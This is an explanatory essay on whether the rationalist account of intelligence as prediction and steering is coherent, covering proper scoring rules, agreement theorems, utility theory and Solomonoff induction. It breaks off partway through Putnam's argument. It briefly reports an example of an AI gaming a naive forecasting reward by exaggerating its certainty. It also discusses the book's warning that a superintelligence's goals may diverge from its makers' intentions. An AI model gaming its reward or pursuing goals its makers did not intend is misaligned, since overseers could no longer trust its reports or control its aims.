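# Intelligence as the power to predict the future: is the rationalist account coherent, and what does it imply about superintelligence?

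## What is the rationalist picture of intelligence?

The rationalists are a loose community of writers and researchers who study good reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. They gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their views have little in common with the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. They hold a distinctive view of intelligence and draw from it an alarming conclusion about superintelligence, a system that exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The best-known statement of both is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares.

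The view consists of three claims. The first is that intelligence is whatever predicts and steers the world. The second is that intelligence comes in degrees, on a general scale that extends far above humans. The third is that more intelligence brings more power over what happens. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, but the book's argument depends on all three.

The pairing of prediction with steering is older than the book. Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, divided good reasoning into two skills. Epistemic rationality is steadily making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality is "steering reality" toward the future one wants. Probability theory sets the standard for belief, and decision theory sets the standard for action. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can fully meet these standards, because the calculations are intractable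 for most real problems, and gave this as the reason LessWrong is a whole website rather than a single page of axioms. Some rationalists came to AI from this ideal. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, a 2011 essay on the website Facing the Intelligence Explosion, gives an understanding of rationality as the main reason to take machine superintelligence seriously.

### Intelligence as a kind of work

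In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain their definition by comparing intelligence with engines. A physicist would define an engine as something like "anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all count as engines because they do this, though they have almost nothing in common on the inside. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "an intelligent device is anything that does intelligence's work."

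Rationalists use "prediction" to mean assigning probabilities to what one will observe, before observing it. People can do this without consciously using numbers. Someone who looks out of a window expecting a blue or grey sky, and would be astonished by a black one, has already made a prediction. "Steering" means choosing actions that bring about a chosen outcome. The supplement's examples are deliberately unlike human minds. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual can, and Stockfish, a chess program, steers the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. Neither has to be conscious or well read to count as predicting or steering.

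Yudkowsky and Soares justify treating prediction and steering as the only two kinds of work intelligence does by appealing to mathematical results about how to grade forecasts and what consistent choice requires. The difference between the two matters most for their argument. Predictions are all checked against the same reality, so good predictors with the same information tend to agree. Any competent system trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, not plaid. Skill at steering doesn't produce similar agreement about goals, since two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite things. Making an AI more capable therefore tends to correct its predictions, but nothing in the process pushes its goals towards the ones its makers intended.

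Prediction and steering are harder to separate in an actual mind than in theory. Predicting the physical world well requires designing experiments, building the apparatus, and changing the plan when, for example, the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a small act of steering. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can make a superintelligence safe simply by building one that only predicts.

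### A scale without a ruler

The claim that intelligence lies on a general scale starts from a comparison between species. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale descends miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in vehicles they built, though their ancestors never had to do either. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares credit this to versatility, the ability to learn about things we have no evolved instincts for.

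Machines differ in versatility too. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could not play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, also produced record-breaking chess and strong play on Atari video games, but they could not do an everyday errand such as fetching milk from a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to what a mind learns rather than what it already knows. If two people move to a new town, Alice might memorise the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual errands, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps lay out the streets of another town.

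This account does not provide a way to measure intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mind is more general when it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but they admit that they cannot formally define "wider range". This matters little when comparing a human with a fruit fly, since the human's range is wider by almost any count. It matters more when two minds are each better at different things, because the comparison then depends on how the tasks are weighted, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify.

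Rationalists do not claim that humans, or anything else, are at the top of the scale of intelligence. The rationalist wiki entry *general intelligence* distinguishes general intelligence from both perfect and human-level intelligence, so a mind could be weaker than ours and still highly general. On this account, humans occupy part of the scale, and there is no reason to expect it to stop where they do.

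### From intelligence to power

The third claim has the longest history in rationalist writing and the simplest evidence. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* ranks the human brain, three pounds of wet grey tissue, among the most powerful things in the known universe, though five million years ago the ruling predators had teeth and claws. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard intelligence as the special power that made humans the dominant species, and expect a greater intelligence to take over that position.

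Yudkowsky and Soares also use Stockfish to argue that we can be confident a superintelligence would beat humans even though we cannot predict its strategy. A spectator who cannot guess any of Stockfish's moves can still be sure that it will beat any human. The analogy assumes that the world resembles chess in the respects that matter. This is a large assumption, and the definition of intelligence does not support it.

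### Why critics aim at prediction

In the rationalist view, intelligence includes steering as well as prediction. People sometimes summarize the view as "intelligence is the power to apprehend the future ever more precisely", which is wrong because it covers only prediction. A forecaster who knew next year's harvest to the bushel but never acted on it would fit that slogan and change nothing, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that acts.

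Still, critics have a reason to concentrate on prediction. An agent that chooses an action for its outcome needs some idea of what the action will lead to, so bad forecasts spoil good plans. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that exact simulation of the world grows exponentially more complex the further ahead one looks, while simplified models accumulate errors. It concludes that the resulting limit on foresight "places a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions", so that past a certain point extra intelligence would help very little. Prediction is also easier to attack with proofs than the choice of goals, since forecasts, unlike goals, can be wrong.

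Limited prediction doesn't restrict steering as much as it seems to, though. Stockfish cannot reliably predict which reply its opponent will choose, so it searches for a move that leaves it well placed against all the good replies, then calculates again once the opponent has moved. A driver in fog similarly adjusts as more of the road becomes visible. A limit on long-range forecasts constrains someone who can watch and correct far less than someone who must commit to a plan in advance.

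### Laplace's intellect

The idea of ranking minds by their foresight goes back at least to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and was vast enough to analyse these data. It could capture the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

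Readers usually stop there, but Laplace went on to compare humans with this intellect. He wrote that astronomy gives a "feeble idea" of it, and that the search for truth continually leads the human mind towards it, though the mind will always remain "infinitely removed". In his view, this tendency makes humans superior to animals, and progress in it "distinguishes nations and ages". So Laplace already had a ranking with an ideal predictor at the top and creatures below it. His example of progress was a comet whose long tail spread terror across Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. According to Laplace, observation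 confirmed this date.

Laplace thought chance was a name for missing knowledge. Suppose one of three urns is filled with black balls and the other two with white. Someone who knows only this should give a probability of one third that a ball from the third urn is black. Someone who also knows that the first urn holds white balls should say one half, and someone who knows that the first two both do should say one. The probability changes with what the person knows, even though the ball is the same. Rationalists treat probability in much the same way, as a measure of what a mind knows, although Yudkowsky remarks in the 2009 essay that his interest in the theory does not come from its being "the holy word handed down from Laplace". Laplace's intellect also lacks half of what rationalists mean by intelligence, because it sees everything but does not act.

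The image was less original and less well founded than its fame suggests. *Was physics ever deterministic?* (van Strien, 2021) traces similar statements to several French contemporaries of Laplace and to the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich, who published a more careful version in 1758. Laplace voiced the idea in a lecture in 1773, but it became famous only after the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond took it up in a lecture in 1872. *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (van Strien, 2014) argues that Laplace based the idea on the philosophical principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and did not derive it from his mechanics. That derivation would have required a theorem that certain equations of motion have only one solution, which mathematicians proved later.

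### "Determined" and "predictable"

Laplace conflated determinism with predictability, which the rest of the argument has to distinguish. Determinism is the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix every later state. It would be true or false even if no mind existed. Predictability concerns what a particular predictor can work out with the information and computing power it has.

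Determinism and predictability can each occur without the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the standard example is a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Newton's laws fix the ball's path completely, but every bounce off the obstacle magnifies any small difference in aim. After several bounces, two shots that began almost identically follow very different paths, so anyone whose knowledge of the starting direction is slightly off will soon be unable to predict where the ball will go.

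By contrast, radium decay is predictable in large samples but may not be determined. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom does not settle when it will decay. Yet physicists know radium's half-life very precisely and can forecast very well how much of a large sample will be left after a given time. The indeterminism is disputed, because David Bohm's 1952 version of the theory is deterministic and, for non-relativistic quantum mechanics, gives the same experimental predictions. So physicists have not settled whether our world is deterministic, and perhaps experiments never will.

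The rationalist picture needs only a thesis weaker than determinism, that much of the world is predictable to some degree and that better minds can predict more of it. Van Kampen (1991) points out in *Determinism and predictability* that predictability comes in degrees and varies with the phenomenon, while determinism is a yes-or-no principle that nobody can verify or falsify. Refuting determinism would therefore leave most of the rationalist account intact, and proving it would not save the account if the predictors still could not do the calculations.

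### What "incoherent" could mean

Critics who call the picture incoherent often mean different things. Some mean that the ideal is impossible, because no mind could know the whole future. Both sides largely agree that perfect prediction is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like ours could have the computing power to predict its actual future, Laplace thought the ideal out of human reach, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that "no finite mind can be perfectly efficient". But we can still rank predictors by how close they come to the ideal, just as engineers compare engines with the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows, though no real engine attains it. The impossibility would be a problem for the rationalists if the limits on any predictor lay only a little above the best humans.

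Someone may object that the definition misses what intelligence is, because predicting words or prices is not the same as understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that others may define "intelligence" as they like, since "words are just words", and that their warning is about the work that intelligence does. This is a fair reply if the dispute is about vocabulary, but it fails if the hardest parts of that work, such as inventing a new science, need an understanding that prediction cannot supply.

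A third group of critics denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) proposes a nonlinear model, in which a system can combine outstanding general ability with errors that look absurd to us. On this model, an AI that makes a silly mistake may still have general intelligence, and a superb result on an IQ test doesn't justify broad conclusions about its other abilities. If that is right, "far above humans" has no clear meaning unless we specify which abilities are being compared.

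The remaining objection is that the conclusion about superintelligence does not follow. Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand" that puts their conclusion into the definition. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, shows how that could happen. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. "More intelligence brings more power" is then true by definition, and we can't infer anything from it about a machine that excels at mathematics or code. If intelligence is instead skill with abstract concepts, the claim is a factual one, and Patel's observation that physicists do not run the world is evidence against it.

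A rationalist can reply that intelligence is what a mind achieves relative to its resources. Stalin had an army, a secret police and an enormous state, so a fair test of his intelligence would give somebody else the same state. Nobody can run that test, but every chess game is a test of this kind because both players start with the same pieces. This is partly why the Stockfish comparison is persuasive, and also why it may be misleading.

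## How is prediction scored, and what would a perfect score be?

Forecasters are harder to rank than chess players, who can be compared by counting wins. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance has allowed for a dry day, so neither a dry day nor a wet one shows whether 80% was the right number. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless hold that there is, roughly speaking, "only one really good way" to evaluate a predictor, whatever it is predicting. Their claim that prediction is objective, while the choice of goals is not, depends on the arithmetic of scoring.

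### Why the obvious reward fails

One simple way to score a forecaster is to reward her in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an engineer who trains an AI this way. The AI learns to assign a huge number to every possible outcome. The engineer then requires the numbers to add up to at most 100%, and the AI puts all 100% on the most likely outcome.

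Suppose the chance of rain is 80%. A forecaster who claims that rain is certain earns a reward of 1 on eight days in ten and nothing on the other two, an average of 0.80. An honest forecast of 80% earns 0.8 on the wet days and 0.2 on the dry ones, which averages 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64 because it mistakenly leaves out the dry days.) In general, a forecast of q earns 0.2 + 0.6q on average. This rises steadily up to q = 1, so any exaggeration raises the average reward. Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* gives a similar example, in which a light flashes red six times in ten, blue twice and green twice. A player who spreads a dollar of play money in those proportions wins an average of 44 cents a round, while a player who stakes the whole dollar on red wins an average of 60 cents.

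The reward also makes forecasts less useful, since a forecaster who thinks the chance is 51% and one who thinks it is 99% will both announce 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject this "linear score" despite its "intuitive appeal". Grading by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is no better, because the best policy is then to claim certainty whenever the chance is above one half, as the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out.

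### Rules under which honesty pays

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best average score only by reporting what she really believes. The Brier score is the older of the two best-known examples. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, in 1950. His score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

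The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so it is easier to drop the minus sign and call the result a loss. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is one bit if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and about 6.6 bits for 1%.

When the chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who honestly says 80% loses 0.32 bits on each wet day and 2.32 on each dry one, an average of 0.72 per day. A forecaster who claims 99% loses almost nothing on wet days but 6.64 bits on each dry one, an average of 1.34.

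| Forecast of rain (true chance 80%) | Naive reward (higher is better) | Log loss in bits (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.160 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 1.34 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.80 | infinite | 0.200 |

Under both proper rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Rationalists prefer the logarithmic rule because it gives the same total whether a question is forecast whole or in parts. In Yudkowsky's essay, a player gives green a 60% chance on the first flash and then, once green has appeared, gives blue a 25% chance on the second. She could instead have made a single forecast of "green then blue", at 60% × 25% = 15%. Her log loss is 2.74 bits either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The Brier score lacks this property.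 If two coins both land heads, separate 50% forecasts of heads score 0.25 each, or 0.50 in total, but a single 25% forecast of "two heads" scores 0.5625.

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* adds the argument that, when there are three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. This might matter if, for example, a coin is tossed and a die is rolled only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but Amy thinks the die, if rolled, has a one-in-three chance of landing six, while Beatrice thinks the chance is one in two. If the coin lands heads, the die is never rolled, but the Brier score still gives Amy a worse score than Beatrice because of her untested opinion about the die.

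The usual complaint against the logarithmic score is that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens suffers an infinite loss, as in the bottom row of the table. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that this makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. McCutcheon accepts the infinite loss, since someone who truly gave an event zero probability would take any number of bets against it. A forecaster who had instead allowed one chance in a trillion would lose only about 40 bits.

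A forecaster who knows the true chances and reports them honestly scores best under every proper rule. But real forecasters are all imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. For example, if a river has a 10% chance of flooding each year, a forecast of 0.1% is better than a forecast of 30% by the Brier score (0.100 against 0.130) but worse by log loss (1.00 bits against 0.64).

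The two rules give different results because they weight decisions differently. A householder should buy sandbags once the probability of a flood passes some threshold, which depends on the price of sandbags and the damage a flood would do. Gneiting and Raftery explain that every proper rule for yes-or-no questions amounts to a set of weights on such thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where a forecast of 0.1% does the most harm. Only the logarithm has the properties that Yudkowsky and McCutcheon ask for, but someone with particular decisions to make may reasonably ask for other properties.

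### The floor under every forecast

The perfect log loss is zero, and a forecaster gets it by giving 100% to everything that happens and being right every time. Usually nobody can do this, and the log score gives an exact account of why. Write pᵢ for the true chance of each outcome, meaning here the best probability that anyone could give with the available information, and qᵢ for the forecast. The average loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. Since log qᵢ equals log pᵢ − log(pᵢ/qᵢ), this splits in two:

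average log loss = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The part that contains only the true chances is their entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The rest is the forecaster's divergence from the true chances, which is never negative and is zero only when the forecast matches them exactly. (The natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1, so Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ, which is zero.) In the rain example, the entropy is 0.72 bits. The forecaster who says 99% adds 0.62 bits of divergence, for a total of 1.34. Her Brier score splits the same way, into an unavoidable 0.160 and 0.036 from the gap between her forecast and the true chance.

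A better mind can drive its divergence to zero by reasoning well about what it already knows, but the entropy falls only when it learns something new. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates this with an example, adapted here to weather. Suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of day apart should say 50% every morning. She is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she calls 50% likely happen 50% of the time, but she still loses one bit a day. If she gets a barometer that distinguishes the two kinds of day, her loss falls to 0.47 bits a day with no improvement in her reasoning.

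How much uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on what a forecaster can observe. With Laplace's urns, the right probability changed as the observer learned more. Laplace's intellect observes everything in a deterministic world, so for it the entropy of every question would be zero. If radium decay is really undetermined, some entropy would remain even for that intellect.

There are also questions where all the loss is divergence. The quadrillionth decimal digit of pi has no entropy, because it follows from the definition of pi. Someone who cannot calculate it and gives each possible digit a 10% chance loses 3.3 bits, and a better calculator could avoid that whole loss without making any observations. How much a superintelligence would gain over the best humans by thinking alone depends on how much of our error calculation could remove, as it could for the digit of pi but not for the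 coin.

If nobody can measure the toss of a fair coin, the ideal forecaster says 50% on every flip and loses one bit each time. A superintelligence could do no better than a child who knows that the coin is fair. After twenty flips, both will have given the sequence that occurred a probability of one in 1,048,576. Yudkowsky's essay explains that such a tiny probability counts against a forecaster only if somebody else did better, for example by writing down the exact sequence beforehand in a sealed envelope.

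A forecast can be precise, putting most of its probability on a narrow range, without being accurate, which means matching the actual chances. Yudkowsky's example is the number of cents in the price of a bag of walnuts. One theory gives a 90% chance to exactly 51, and a vaguer one gives 9% to each number from 50 to 59, or 90% in total. If the number is 51, the odds shift tenfold in favour of the precise theory. If it is 52, 51 and 58 on three visits to the shop, the precise theory gave that sequence a chance of about one in a million, and the vaguer one gave it about one in a thousand. Which theory scores better therefore depends on whether the price stays at 51.

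The log score doesn't reward timid forecasts either. On ten yes-or-no questions, someone who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated and loses 10 bits. Someone who puts 90% on her favoured answers and gets two wrong is overconfident, but loses only 7.9 bits because she can partly tell true from false. The slogan that intelligence apprehends the future "ever more precisely" therefore holds only while a forecaster still has divergence to remove or facts to gather. After that, more precision makes her forecasts worse.

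### Do good predictors agree?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect good predictors with the same information to converge. They write that better minds will "concentrate more and more of their anticipations on the truth". This is not quite right, because good predictors approach the best available probabilities, which can stay spread across different outcomes for ever, as with the coin. Mathematicians have proved a version of the corrected claim under certain assumptions.

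The central result is a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it for two observers with different prior beliefs, the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. If the observers agree about which events have zero probability and keep watching the same data, they will eventually give similar probabilities to every future event. For example, two people who begin with different hunches about a coin's bias will both learn it from enough tosses.

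The condition about zero is less innocent than it sounds. Suppose one observer is certain that the coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. No number of tosses will bring them together, because updating multiplies a starting probability by the weight of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that compatible starting beliefs of this kind are essentially necessary for opinions to merge. Nor can a predictor avoid the problem by assuming nothing. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes it as a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. (Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, is an attempt to escape this.)

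Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem applies to people who have seen different evidence. If they share a prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) accordingly limits the result to "like-minded" individuals. *Change My View* (2026), a study of online persuasion, presents both theorems as holding only under "sufficiently stringent assumptions".

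Shared evidence can drive rational people apart. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) gives an example in which two people wonder whether the best policy is liberal or conservative on the economy and on immigration. One gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on each issue, and the other gives it 3/8. Both then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative. Each follows the rules of probability, and their figures move to 3/4 and 1/4. The gap can last forever if the evidence never distinguishes between the two remaining possibilities.

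This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than it first appears. Two possibilities that no evidence can distinguish must give the same predictions about that evidence. Danenberg's pair end up agreeing about what they will observe but disagreeing about what lies behind it, much as Bohm's version of quantum mechanics and the usual one give the same predictions but different accounts of what lies behind them. The pair would make different predictions only if asked about a new kind of observation, on which the possibilities differ. Forecasts about unprecedented events may well involve such observations.

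There is a stronger argument that models will converge when there are many past cases to check them against. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves that if two parties agree on the data but their models differ substantially, the data can be used to improve at least one of the models. Suppose that on a certain thousand days one model gives rain a 70% chance and another gives it 40%. If it rained on 400 of those days, the first model was wrong; if it rained on 700, the second was; and if it rained on 550, both were. The modellers correct whichever was wrong and look for further disagreements. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount. Since that score cannot go below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the two models nearly agree. But the method needs many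 past cases, and nobody has a large record of encounters with a superintelligence.

Agreement between models is not evidence of accuracy either, because models can agree while being badly wrong. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that different people train separately on samples from the same source. Two nearly perfect models must agree, but according to the paper, very few settings allow nearly perfect prediction. In one of its examples, almost every component that a learner can draw on is useless, and a single rare one predicts perfectly. Until someone draws the rare one, separate learners will produce much the same poor forecasts.

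A forecaster's score also depends on which questions are asked. Someone who forecasts only whether the sun will rise tomorrow will have a nearly perfect record. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters face exactly the same situations, since the weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others. Organisers choose the questions in a forecasting contest, and developers choose them for an AI when they select its training data. Yudkowsky and Soares left this gap when they could not define a "wider range" of environments. A score is objective once somebody has fixed the questions and the scoring rule, but judging who is "better at predicting" in general also requires some way of weighing one subject against another.

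### Goals have no score

The mathematics of steering is different. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions for an agent's choices between gambles to be consistent. The agent can compare any two gambles. Its preferences don't run in circles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to it as B. And if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third thing doesn't reverse the preference. They proved that such an agent behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

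The theorem doesn't determine what the numbers are. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, whose tastes are the reverse. If they are offered a closed box with a 70% chance of containing pepperoni, they can agree about the 70%, but Alice should take the box and Bob should leave it. We can't judge how well either of them steers without knowing their goal, so in this sense the goal is a free parameter. Much of the skill of steering is still common to all goals. For example, an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing their destination.

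The supplement somewhat overstates the theorem when it says that an efficient agent must be well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived beliefs and utilities together from an agent's choices, so the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares want does have a proof, though under Savage's stronger assumptions.

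A more serious worry is how little the result excludes. Yudkowsky and Soares retell Aesop's fable of the fox who leaps for some grapes, fails, and decides that they were probably sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, he has either wasted his leap or missed a bargain. But his behaviour is consistent if he values exercise and pride as well as grapes. They partly allow for this in a footnote, claiming only that no *simple* utility function, fixed over time, fits the fox. The theorem also leaves open whether any goal is objectively correct, which is a question for moral philosophy, but it does show that consistency alone will not lead an agent to any particular goal. That is enough for the contrast with prediction, where a developer can correct errors by scoring forecasts against events. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no similar score for whether an AI is steering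 where its makers want.

### Good predictions need steering

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the division between prediction and steering is not clean, because good prediction requires planning and carrying out experiments. The split between entropy and divergence shows how much it depends on them. Once a forecaster has reasoned as well as possible, only new information can improve her score, and getting that information is an act of steering. The forecaster without a barometer will still say 50% however long she thinks, and she can do better only if someone builds one.

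Choosing what to find out is also a skill, and the log score can measure it. McCutcheon describes a guessing game in which one player thinks of a number from 1 to 1024 and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Asking whether the number is above 512 always gains one bit, and a player who keeps halving the remaining numbers will finish in ten questions. Asking whether it is above 256 is riskier, because a no gains two bits but a yes gains only 0.415. Yes is three times as likely, so the average gain is 0.81 bits. Scientists face the same kind of choice when they decide which experiment to pay for, but they aren't given a list of the possible answers.

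This dependence also weakens the claim that good predictors converge. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes that both observers keep seeing the same data, but predictors that run their own experiments will gather the data relevant to their goals. In the same valley, a general will look for enemy troops and a farmer will look for blight. They may be equally skilled and still give different forecasts for the valley until they share what they have found.

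## Is there a single scale of intelligence with an ideal predictor at the top?

The log score ranks forecasters only after someone has chosen the questions. To rank minds in general, we would need a predictor that does well on any question, so that we could measure how far every other mind falls short of it. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a predictor, Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. He later suggested using it as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data.

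### Averaging over every hypothesis

The method turns a prediction problem into a string of 0s and 1s. The predictor sees the string so far and gives a probability for the next bit. Each hypothesis is a program that also gives such probabilities, and the method takes a weighted average of their forecasts. Hypotheses that gave a high probability to the bits that occurred gain weight, and the others lose it.

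An example with three hypotheses shows the arithmetic. Suppose "every bit is 1" starts with half the weight, and "the bits alternate, beginning with 1" and "the bits are fair coin tosses" start with a quarter each. The bits then arrive as 101010.

| Bits seen so far | Weight of "every bit is 1" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" | Average's forecast that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
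| none | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1010 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 101010 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The first 0 rules out the hypothesis "every bit is 1", which assigned it probability zero. Each new bit doubles the weight of the alternating hypothesis relative to the coin hypothesis.

The average never does much worse than its best member. The probability it gives to a whole string is the weighted sum of its members' probabilities, so it is at least any one member's probability times that member's starting weight, w. The average's total log loss therefore exceeds that member's by at most −log₂ w bits. Statisticians call this excess the regret. The alternating hypothesis started with a weight of one quarter, so the regret against it is at most −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. On the string 1010, the hypothesis loses nothing and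 the average loses 1.91 bits. The average's total would never reach 2 bits, even if the pattern continued for ever.

Solomonoff induction does this with all computable hypotheses. There are infinitely many, but they can share a total weight of 1, just as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The usual scheme halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. A hypothesis that needs 1,000 bits therefore starts with a weight of 2^−1000. If it turns out to be the best one, the predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than it would have lost by using only that hypothesis from the start.

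These weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate it with a question from an intelligence test. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Both rules fit the evidence, and we choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

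Sterkenburg also gives a convergence theorem, which follows from Blackwell and Dubins's result. If a computable process generates the bits, even a random one such as a biased coin, the predictor's forecasts approach the true chances with probability one. The theorem assumes that nature is computable, but the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature did not share statisticians' limitations. The regret bound does not need this assumption, because it holds on every sequence against every computable rival.

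### Putnam's argument

Nobody can run this predictor. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal logic.

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence of bits that it predicts badly at every step. The predictor gives a probability that the next bit is 1. If that probability is above one half, we set the bit to 0. Otherwise, we set it to 1. The predictor never gives the actual bit more than 50%, so its log loss is at least one bit per step. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule. Someone with that program could predict the whole sequence without error.

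A simple sequence defeats Laplace's rule of succession. After n bits, of which s were 1s, the rule gives the next bit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. To build the sequence, we always choose the bit the rule rates less likely, and choose 1 when there is a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. After one of each it returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, which raises it to 3/5 and makes the fourth bit 0. The result is 10101010…, a pattern a child could continue after seeing a few bits. The rule never detects the pattern because it counts the 1s and ignores their order. Its total log loss over the first six bits is 7.1 bits, compared with 6 for predicting 50% every time.

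Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem. Suppose we give half the weight to Laplace's rule and half to "1 and 0 alternate, beginning with 1". The new predictor learns 1010… quickly, but it has its own troublesome sequence. It first gives 1 a 75% chance, so the sequence begins with 0. That eliminates the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The sequence continues as 01101010…, which is also easy for a person to continue.

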